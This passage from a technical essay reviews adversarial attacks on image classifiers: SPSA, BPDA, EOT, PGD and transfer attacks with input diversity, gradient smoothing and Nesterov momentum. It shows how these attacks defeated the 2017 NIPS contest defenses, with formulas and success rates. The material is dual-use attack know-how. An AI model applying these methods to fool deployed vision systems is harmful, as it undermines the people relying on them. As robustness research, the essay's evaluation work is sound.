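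$$m(x)=z_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}z_j(x)$$

A negative margin means that the classifier mislabels the image. Each step of the attack runs as follows:

1. Draw a random direction $v$ in which every entry is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.
2. Compute the margin at $x+\delta v$ and at $x-\delta v$, where $\delta$ is a small number.
3. Estimate the gradient as

$$g=\frac{m(x+\delta v)-m(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v$$

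4. Repeat this for many random directions and average the estimates.
5. Move the image so as to lower the margin, and bring it back within the bound.

The estimate is correct on average. For a small $\delta$, the difference in the third step is close to $2\delta\sum_j v_j\,\partial_j m$, where $\partial_j m$ is the true rate of change for color value $j$. This gives

$$g_i\approx v_i\sum_j v_j\,\partial_j m$$

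The term with $j=i$ equals $\partial_i m$, because $v_i^2=1$. In every other term, $v_iv_j$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, so those terms average to zero.

With two pixels and a true gradient of $(3,1)$, the direction $(1,1)$ gives the estimate $(4,4)$, and the direction $(1,-1)$ gives $(2,-2)$. Their average is $(3,1)$. The reversed directions, $(-1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, give the same estimates. A contest image has 268,203 color values, so a single estimate is almost entirely noise, and the attack has to average a great many.

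Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 directions per step and up to 100 steps. A full run would evaluate the model about 1.6 million times per image, although many attacks succeeded within ten steps. They also varied the number of directions in attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, using 100 images, a bound of 2 and up to 300 steps. Its accuracy fell from 29% with 256 directions to 21% with 512, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192.

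SPSA also requires the model's scores, which attackers could not see in the 2017 contest or its 2018 successor. At these settings, SPSA is therefore mainly useful to researchers testing a defense they have access to, and is a poor guide to what an outsider could do.

At a bound of 2, transferred examples had left an otherwise undefended classifier behind JPEG compression with 15% accuracy, and SPSA reduced this to 0%. Thomas combined JPEG compression with other operations, and neither Uesato and colleagues nor Athalye and colleagues report an attack on his whole defense. But Athalye and colleagues describe a method for attacking such operations that needs less computation, which they call backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the real compression on the image but computes the gradient as if the compression had changed nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong at each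 step but good enough over many steps. With this method and EOT, they broke each of five image transformations from another paper, including JPEG compression as well as cropping and rescaling.

The denoiser has a usable gradient, so attacking it does not require SPSA. The 0% that Uesato and colleagues report for the denoiser in their main results comes from PGD.

They also used SPSA to check a model for gradient masking. If a model's gradients are misleading, a method that doesn't use them should do better than PGD. An adversarially trained classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs in ten classes, had 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA at a bound of 8. For only 0.2% of the images, SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed. They call this far from conclusive, but it suggests that the model had really become harder to fool.

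### Which systems failed

The table lists the attacks on contest methods. "Before" is the accuracy under the strongest earlier attack used in each comparison, not the accuracy on clean images.

| Attack | System | Bound | Images | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Uesato and colleagues | Own replication of the logit-guided denoiser | 2 | 1,000 | 75 | 0 |
| PGD, Athalye and Carlini | TSAIL's released code | 4 | Not stated | 75.2 | 0 |
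| EOT, Athalye and colleagues | Random resizing and padding, ordinary Inception v3 | About 8 | 1,000 | 32.8 (bound of 10) | 0.0 |
| EOT, Uesato and colleagues | Own replication of random resizing and padding | 2 | 1,000 | 36 | About 1 |
| SPSA, Uesato and colleagues | JPEG compression, undefended classifier | 2 | 1,000 | 15 | 0 |

TSAIL's entry averaged the logits of four classifiers, each behind its own denoiser. Athalye and Carlini describe the defense as one denoiser in front of a standard classifier and do not say whether they attacked all four together. The full entry would probably have failed too, because averaging logits is differentiable and the entry made no random choices, so PGD still applies and only needs more computation.

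The case of iyswim is less certain because its entry used the ensemble adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2. Uesato and colleagues deliberately tested each defensive idea on its own, without adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues give a figure only for Inception v3. Neither paper therefore has a result comparable to the figures of at least 86.1% that Xie and colleagues measured with adversarial training.

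EOT would probably work on the entry as well, for two reasons. First, Tramèr and colleagues had acknowledged that iterative white-box attacks still defeated ensemble adversarial training, so the classifier behind the resizing was weak. Second, averaging over 30 draws would probably not have helped. If an image fools a single random draw with probability $q$, it fools ten in a row with probability $q^{10}$, which exceeds one half only when $q$ is above 0.93. Most of the images that met the ten-out-of-ten standard must therefore have fooled nearly every draw, and averaging more draws does not correct an error that occurs in nearly all of them.

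### Signs of trouble in the original tests

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from how someone built a defense. They distinguish operations without a usable derivative, randomness, and computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They list several results that should make a reader suspect it:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
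- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger bound does not make the attack more successful.

Two of these signs were already visible in iyswim's own tests. With 21 patterns, one-step FGSM did more damage to the randomized Inception v3 than the iterative attacks did, although the comparison is imperfect because the iterative attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works. The adversarially trained model used in the defense was also more accurate at larger FGSM bounds.

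These signs would not have revealed the denoiser's weakness, because it does not hide its gradient. Uesato and colleagues conclude that a model's resistance to transferred examples may show only that it differs from the model the attacker used. Transferred examples at a bound of 2 barely reduced the denoiser's accuracy, but PGD reduced it to zero.

They express this as a gap between two quantities. The adversarial risk of a model is its average loss when an attacker finds the worst image within the bound every time:

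$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(x',y)\Big]$$

Researchers usually can't compute this maximum, so they run an attack and measure the loss $\hat L$ on the images it finds, which can never exceed $L$. Uesato and colleagues call the difference $L-\hat L$ the model's obscurity to that attack. If the loss is the error rate, a model with 75% accuracy under one attack and 0% under another has an obscurity of 75 percentage points to the first. A defense's contest score is also measured against particular attacks, so readers can't tell from it how large this gap is.

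### Whether an oblivious attacker is a fair test

Liao and colleagues argued that defenses against black-box attacks are more desirable because white-box attacks are less likely in practice. The contest had a similar premise, and the denoiser did well in it. Uesato and colleagues call most reported progress on white-box robustness illusory, but they list the denoiser and ensemble adversarial training as real progress against black-box attackers.

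Athalye and Carlini rejected the oblivious attacker, who is unaware of the defense, as a standard for judging security. Carlini and Wagner had introduced this attacker in 2017 to show that some defenses failed even against an extremely weak opponent, so withstanding it was never meant to show that a defense was secure. Many earlier defenses had withstood it too. Athalye and Carlini argued that any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place and try to get around it. Even a black-box attacker may know the type of defense and lack only its exact parameters.

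This objection is hard to answer for TSAIL's defense. Its code and trained weights were public, so attackers had everything they needed for a white-box attack on anyone who used it as released. Keeping the weights secret would have prevented a direct white-box attack, but the design would still have been public.

Athalye and Carlini also argued that defenses which fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones. They base this on their experience with earlier defenses and report no black-box test of the denoiser. The contest provides some support, since one attack fooled TSAIL's entry on 88% of the images without access to it. But the entry's average of 95.3% shows that most attackers who could not see the defense failed, even though a white-box attacker would probably have succeeded on every image. The 0% result therefore refutes the claim of white-box robustness in TSAIL's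 abstract, but not the narrower claim that the denoiser helps against attackers who know nothing about it.

Some of the confusion came from the word "white-box". RobustML, a public list of white-box defenses and their claims, gives 75% accuracy at a bound of 4 for the denoiser, although Liao and colleagues had tested the denoiser only with attacks that ignored it. For random resizing, the list gives 86% at a bound of 10, which appears to combine two experiments. Accuracy was 86.1% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no such bound, and 87.9% under FGSM at a bound of 10.

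### Adaptive evaluation becomes the norm

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They did not single out contest entries. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Madry's adversarial training, which uses PGD examples, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 8, and they found no sign that it obfuscated gradients.

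They advised treating an adaptive attack as the final test. Researchers should first specify the defense completely, then have someone attack it using everything known about it. If the defense is changed in response, it needs a new attack designed for the new version. By this definition, no attack in the contest's final was adaptive, because attacks and defenses had the same deadline and nobody could study a finished defense.

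They also proposed that an attacker should at least know the model's architecture and how it was trained, and be allowed to query it. They saw no point in limiting the attacker's computing power, since a defense is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. The contest had withheld the defenses' designs, ruled out queries and limited attacks to five seconds per image.

In *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?*, Carlini recalls that in 2020 he expected the answer to be "undeniably". He checked by studying thirteen newer defenses with Florian Tramèr, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry. They found that no single strategy would have worked against all of them, and concluded that researchers have to tailor adaptive attacks by hand.

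Comparing many models still requires a fixed test, usually AutoAttack, a set of white-box and black-box attacks that the user doesn't need to tune. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool, and *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, uses it to score them. But a fixed set of attacks has the same weakness as the contest's pool, because people can build defenses that happen to resist those particular attacks. RobustBench therefore also accepts adaptive evaluations from outsiders, especially when there are signs that AutoAttack overestimated a model's robustness.

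Researchers have continued to disagree about randomized defenses. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff and colleagues (2019) combined many random image operations and reported that the resulting defense withstood PGD even after they accounted for obfuscated gradients. Other researchers later found that the attack used in this evaluation was ineffective, so the evaluation had probably overestimated the defense's robustness. They then built the strongest defense of this type they could for a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The usual EOT attack reduced its accuracy by only 19%, but an improved attack reduced it by 83%. One failed EOT attack is therefore weak evidence that a randomized defense works, particularly if the defense combines many transformations.

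### White-box accuracy on ImageNet since then

Adversarial training was difficult at ImageNet's scale in 2018, but it is now practical, and most of the robust ImageNet models in current rankings use it. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares such models under AutoAttack at a bound of 4, the smallest used in the contest, and their accuracy ranges from 26% to 64%. One of the stronger models, MeanSparse Swin-L, labels 78.80% of clean images correctly and 62.12% under attack. PGD reduced the accuracy of TSAIL's denoiser to 0% at the same bound.

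This robustness still reduces accuracy on clean images. In VanillaBench, the robust ImageNet models score on average 17.88 percentage points lower on clean images than the best ordinary model, and 9.48 points lower than the median one. The denoiser had lowered Inception v3's clean accuracy by only half a point.

The choice of attack still affects the scores, though far less than in 2018. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images at a bound of 4. Eleven of its models have accuracies of 38.8% to 53.6% under AutoAttack, 2.3 to 6.0 points lower than under PGD.

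## Later transfer attacks on the same defenses

The white-box attacks of 2018 relied on access to the defenses, which the contest had ruled out. Researchers also kept attacking the top defenses without that access. They built adversarial examples on public source models and tested whether the examples also fooled the defenses. They usually targeted TSAIL's denoiser (HGD), iyswim's random resizing and padding, and Anil Thomas's third-place entry, which papers often call NIPS-r3. By 2019, the best of these attacks fooled all three on more than 90% of images at a perturbation bound of 16.

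Most of this work extends MI-FGSM and, like TSAIL, treats poor transfer as overfitting to the source model. Better optimizers and more varied data reduce overfitting when training a network, so an attacker can similarly change the update rule or vary the source model's input. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaces MI-FGSM's momentum with a version of Adam, a common training method that also adapts the step for each input value. On 1,000 images at a bound of 16, this raised transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4 from 54.3% to 60.7%. Varying the source model's input brought much larger gains against the contest's defenses.

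### Random resizing at every step

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* came mostly from members of iyswim, who turned their own defense into an attack. Each step runs as follows:

1. With probability $p$, resize the current image to a random width from 299 to 329 pixels and place it at random in a square of 330. Otherwise, leave it as it is.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss through that operation.
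3. Add the gradient to the running total and move the image, as in MI-FGSM.

As in Sangxia's contest entry, the random changes keep the attack from relying on the exact position of every pixel. Sangxia averaged several random draws per step, but this attack needs only one because its running total combines draws from different steps. It therefore computes no more gradients than MI-FGSM. The team also tried rotation and flipping, which transferred less well.

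Raising the probability $p$ makes the attack stronger on unseen models but weaker on its source models. With six source models, a perturbation bound of 15 and 5,000 images, random resizing raised MI-FGSM's success rate on the held-out ensemble adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 from 15.8% to 39.4%. With Inception v3 as the only source, success on that model rose only from 4.7% to 7.0%.

The team also added random resizing to its repeat of TSAIL's contest attack, with the same eight source models, 5,000 images and the contest's mixture of bounds. They set $p$ to 0.4. The success rates, in percent, were:

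| Attack | TSAIL | iyswim | Anil Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 14.9 | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| Random resizing without momentum | 22.7 | 58.4 | 48.0 |
| Random resizing with momentum | 20.0 | 69.8 | 64.4 |

The paper's headline figure is an average of 73.0% across six models, compared with 66.4% for MI-FGSM, but three of those models were also source models. On the three defenses alone, the averages are 51.4% and 35.7%, so the six-model averages understate the improvement.

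The attack's source models included the classifier that iyswim used, along with seven others, and its random operation was nearly the same as the defense's. This made it close to a white-box attack on iyswim with expectation over transformation, so the result is hardly a transfer result. The other two defenses changed the image in different ways, so they make a better test. Thomas's entry did much worse than before, while TSAIL's still labeled at least 77% of the images correctly.

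### Smoothing the gradient

The team that built TSAIL's denoiser also developed the attack that broke it without needing access to it. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) first mapped which parts of a picture different classifiers rely on. Ordinary classifiers relied on much the same parts as each other, but defended classifiers relied on different ones. A perturbation fitted to the parts an ordinary source model relies on may therefore miss those a defended model relies on.

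Their remedy was to look for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image:

$$\max_{\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,J\big(T_{ij}(x^{adv}),y\big)$$

Here $T_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ pixels one way and $j$ the other, and the weights $w_{ij}$ are smaller for larger shifts. With shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction, there are 225 copies, and computing a gradient for each would be slow. The team therefore assumed that the gradient at a slightly shifted image is about the same as at the original. The gradient of the whole sum is then

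$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)=W*\nabla_x J(x,y)$$

The right-hand side is a convolution, so the program computes one gradient and replaces each entry with a weighted average of the entries around it. The rest of the attack is unchanged.

As an invented one-dimensional example, suppose three neighboring entries of the gradient are 3, −1 and 2, and the smoothing weights are ¼, ½ and ¼. The middle entry becomes 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75. MI-FGSM's first step would lower the middle pixel and raise its neighbors, but the smoothed version raises the middle pixel.

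Dong and colleagues tried to justify the assumption by showing that a classifier's loss hardly changes when the image moves by up to ten pixels. This result supports translation invariance but not the shortcut, which leaves a gap in the derivation. If the loss were exactly the same for every shifted image, the gradient would shift along with the image. Shifting it back would return the original gradient, so averaging would smooth nothing.

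The same paper also reports that gradients of ordinary models look like noise, while those of defended models follow the visible shapes in the picture. A better explanation is that smoothing may make an ordinary model's gradient more like a defended model's. Smooth patterns should also survive resizing and compression better, and some contestants, including toshi-k, had smoothed their gradients in 2017. Later figures fit this account. In tests from 2025, *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* reports that smoothing slightly lowered MI-FGSM's success on an ordinary Inception v3, from 36.8% to 34.1%.

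Against defended models the gain was large. The team used the contest's 1,000 development images, a bound of 16 and ten steps. Their source models were Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet-152, all without any defense. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Attack | HGD | Random resizing and padding | NIPS-r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.6 | 32.8 | 43.9 |
| MI-FGSM with smoothing | 73.3 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
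| Random resizing | 57.7 | 51.7 | 63.7 |
| Random resizing with smoothing | 82.6 | 81.4 | 83.1 |

Smoothing nearly doubled MI-FGSM's success rate against HGD with almost no extra computation. It even raised one-step FGSM's success rate against HGD from 4.9% to 29.9%. Success rates were much lower when Inception v3 was the only source model. MI-FGSM then fooled HGD on 6.9% of the images without smoothing and 25.7% with it.

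The strongest attack in the table uses four source models and ten steps, so it requires 40 gradients per image, half as many as TSAIL's winning attack of 2017. It would have fit comfortably into the contest's time limit, so that limit does not explain why HGD withstood most attacks in the final. Contestants had the models and computing time to break HGD, but apparently only one of them found an attack that worked.

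### Nesterov momentum and rescaled pixel values

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, added two more ideas from the training of networks. Nesterov momentum computes the gradient at the point to which the running total is about to carry the image, instead of at the current image:

$$x_t^{nes}=x_t+\alpha\mu\, g_t,\qquad g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{nes},y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{nes},y)\|_1}$$

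The step still starts from $x_t$. If the running total is about to carry the image past a good point, the gradient computed further ahead can correct the direction one step earlier. Lin and colleagues expected this to help the attack escape poor solutions that work only on the source model.

Taken literally, the formula would give a look-ahead step of almost zero, because dividing by the L1 norm makes the entries of $g_t$ so small that the image would move by less than a thousandth of a unit. This scaling does not affect MI-FGSM, which uses only the sign of the running total. The program behind the published results presumably divides by the average absolute value of the entries instead.

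The other addition is to attack several rescaled copies of the image at once. The scaling applies to the pixel values and leaves the image's width and height alone:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=0}^{4}J\Big(\frac{x^{adv}}{2^i},\,y\Big)$$

The five copies are made by multiplying the original values by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The argument is that a classifier that handles all the copies about equally well acts like five slightly different classifiers, so the attacker gets some of the benefit of several source models without training more models.

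To check this, Lin and colleagues measured the average loss of four classifiers on 1,000 rescaled images. The loss stayed nearly constant for factors between 0.1 and 1.3. The faintest copy, with a factor of 0.0625, lies just outside that range. The researchers do not know why rescaling has so little effect, but suggest that normalization inside the network may be responsible.

Rescaling seems to account for nearly all of the gain against defended models. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of momentum on their own, using 1,000 images, a bound of 16 and Inception v3 as the source. Nesterov momentum raised success on Inception v4 from 44.5% to 51.9%, but lowered it from 6.5% to 5.7% on the ensemble adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2. When Lin and colleagues added rescaled copies to Nesterov momentum,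 success on that defended model rose from 6.4% to 17.4%.

Their strongest attack combined both additions with random resizing and smoothing. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet validation images at a bound of 16, with four ordinary source models much like those in the smoothing experiments. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Attack | HGD | Random resizing and padding | NIPS-r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
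| MI-FGSM | 36.9 | 29.3 | 40.8 |
| Random resizing with smoothing | 84.8 | 75.3 | 80.7 |
| The same with Nesterov momentum and rescaled copies | 96.1 | 91.3 | 94.4 |

HGD thus labeled fewer than 4% of these images correctly, although the attack used no gradient from the denoiser or from any adversarially trained model. Of the six defenses in this test, only randomized smoothing did noticeably better, and the attack still fooled it 71.4% of the time. Randomized smoothing averages a classifier's predictions over noisy copies of the image and has a mathematical guarantee for small perturbations.

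The lead over the earlier attack is probably smaller than the table suggests. Lin and colleagues smoothed over a window of 7 by 7 pixels, whereas Dong and colleagues had found that success against defended models kept rising until the window reached 15 by 15. For attacks built on Inception ResNet v2 alone and aimed at its ensemble adversarially trained version, Dong and colleagues reported a 59.5% success rate for random resizing with smoothing, while Lin and colleagues reported 35.8%. Lin and colleagues' own attack reached 63.7%, 28 points above their version of the older attack but only four above the original figure. Their attack also used the small window, so it might have gained from a larger one too.

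It is also slower, because five copies, four models and ten steps require computing 200 gradients per image. That is two and a half times as many as TSAIL's 2017 attack, which already took most of the time allowed. This version could not have met the contest's time limit without reducing the computation.

Wang and colleagues extended this approach by averaging the gradient at 11 points around the current image in every step. Combined with the input transformations, their attack fooled seven defenses, including the contest's top three, on an average of 86.6% of images.

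### How closely these tests match the contest

The contest mixed four bounds, but the highest success rates all come from tests at the largest, 16. Only the rerun with random resizing used the contest's mixture, and HGD held up fairly well in it. The smoothing attack fooled HGD on 82.6% of images at a bound of 16. Under the contest's rules, its average would have been roughly between 21%, if it had no effect at the three smaller bounds, and 83%, if it did equally well at all four. The true figure is probably well above the lower limit. TSAIL's own attack scored 13.6% against HGD in the final, which is below this whole range.

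The designers of the later attacks also knew which defenses they would report on. Dong and colleagues chose the size of the smoothing window by measuring success against five defended models, including all three contest defenses, and then reported results on the same defenses and images. A contestant could not have tuned an attack this way. The advantage was probably modest, because success leveled off beyond 15 by 15. Dong and colleagues describe the attack as "unaware of the defense strategies", which is only partly true. Their program never used a defense's gradient, but they knew the defense strategies when they chose the method.

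The source models also had much in common with their targets. TSAIL and iyswim both used an Inception ResNet v2 trained on ImageNet. An ordinary Inception ResNet v2 was among the sources in all the four-model tests and was the best single source for attacking these two defenses. Random resizing with smoothing fooled HGD on 58.7% of the images when built on that model alone, compared with 38.3% when built on Inception v3. The results are weaker evidence of how a defense would fare if its classifier had a different design and different training data.

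HGD's resistance appears to have depended on which models the attacker used. TSAIL had trained its denoisers partly on attacks against seven or eight models together. MI-FGSM attacks built on the same eight models fooled HGD on 14.9% of images at mixed bounds, while those built on four ordinary models fooled it on 38.6% at a bound of 16. The larger bound must explain part of the increase, but the rate for iyswim's defense fell from 45.7% to 32.8% between the same two attacks. The two defenses probably differed because HGD had learned to undo the eight-model attack in particular, while iyswim's classifier was itself one of the eight.

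All of these success rates are for non-targeted attacks, which count any wrong label as a success, so even a rate above 90% is weak evidence of how often an attacker could obtain a chosen label. Dong and colleagues say their method extends easily to targeted attacks. The formula does, but they report no targeted results. The contest gives reason to doubt that a targeted version would work as well, since Sangxia found that random transformations severely weakened his targeted attack.

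### The contest's images and the comparison of attacks

The 1,000 development images stayed in public use after the contest as part of the CleverHans library, a collection of code for adversarial attacks. Researchers could test new attacks on them without assembling their own set. The images are also useful because classifiers make few errors on them without an attack. In the smoothing experiments, plain FGSM from Inception v3 fooled HGD on 2.1% of the images, close to the 1.7% that HGD mislabels with no attack.

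Other researchers selected their own 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. These selections differ in how strictly they exclude images that the classifiers already get wrong, so results vary even for the same attack. For MI-FGSM from Inception v3 to Inception v4, with a bound of 16 and ten steps, TSAIL's original paper reported a success rate of 48.8%, Yin and colleagues 54.3%, and Wang and colleagues 44.5%. This spread of nearly ten points is larger than many of the improvements claimed for new methods. Lin and colleagues report 52.6% for Nesterov momentum on the same pair of models, which is less than Yin and colleagues got from ordinary momentum. Success rates are therefore comparable only within a paper, and even there, researchers may run older attacks with unsuitable settings, as the smoothing window shows.

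### MI-FGSM as a baseline in 2025

Eight years after the contest, researchers still compared new transfer attacks with MI-FGSM, which was no longer close to the best. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* compares attacks built on a single ResNet-34, a fairly small network, using 1,000 images and a bound of 8. These are some of the success rates against HGD and against ViT-S, an undefended vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The times are for a run on the ResNet-34.

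| Attack | HGD (%) | ViT-S (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 5.2 | 8.6 | 20.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 16.9 | 17.4 | 20.9 |
| NCS | 48.1 | 35.6 | 288.4 |

NCS (neighborhood conditional sampling), an attack from 2024, uses gradients from points around the current image. It fooled HGD almost three times as often as MI-FGSM did, but took about 14 times as long. Adding momentum to I-FGSM roughly doubled or tripled its success rate for almost no extra time, so MI-FGSM is a useful baseline that any slower method should beat. Nesterov momentum fooled HGD 16.6% of the time, no better than MI-FGSM.

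Randomly resizing the input removes much of MI-FGSM's disadvantage on ordinary networks. On Inception v3, NCS led MI-FGSM by 62.8% to 36.8% without resizing. With it, MI-FGSM rose to 54.9% and NCS fell slightly to 61.9%. Random resizing and NCS probably have some of the same effect, since both keep the attack from relying on the gradient at one exact image.

These tests also show that attacks often fail to transfer. HGD still classified about half of the images correctly even against NCS, which used one small source model and half the contest's largest perturbation bound. Attacks transferred less often between networks that recognize Chinese traffic signs. Those built on a ResNet-34 always fooled that model, but MI-FGSM fooled a ResNet-101 on only 8.2% of the signs, and the best attack in the comparison fooled it on 15.5%.
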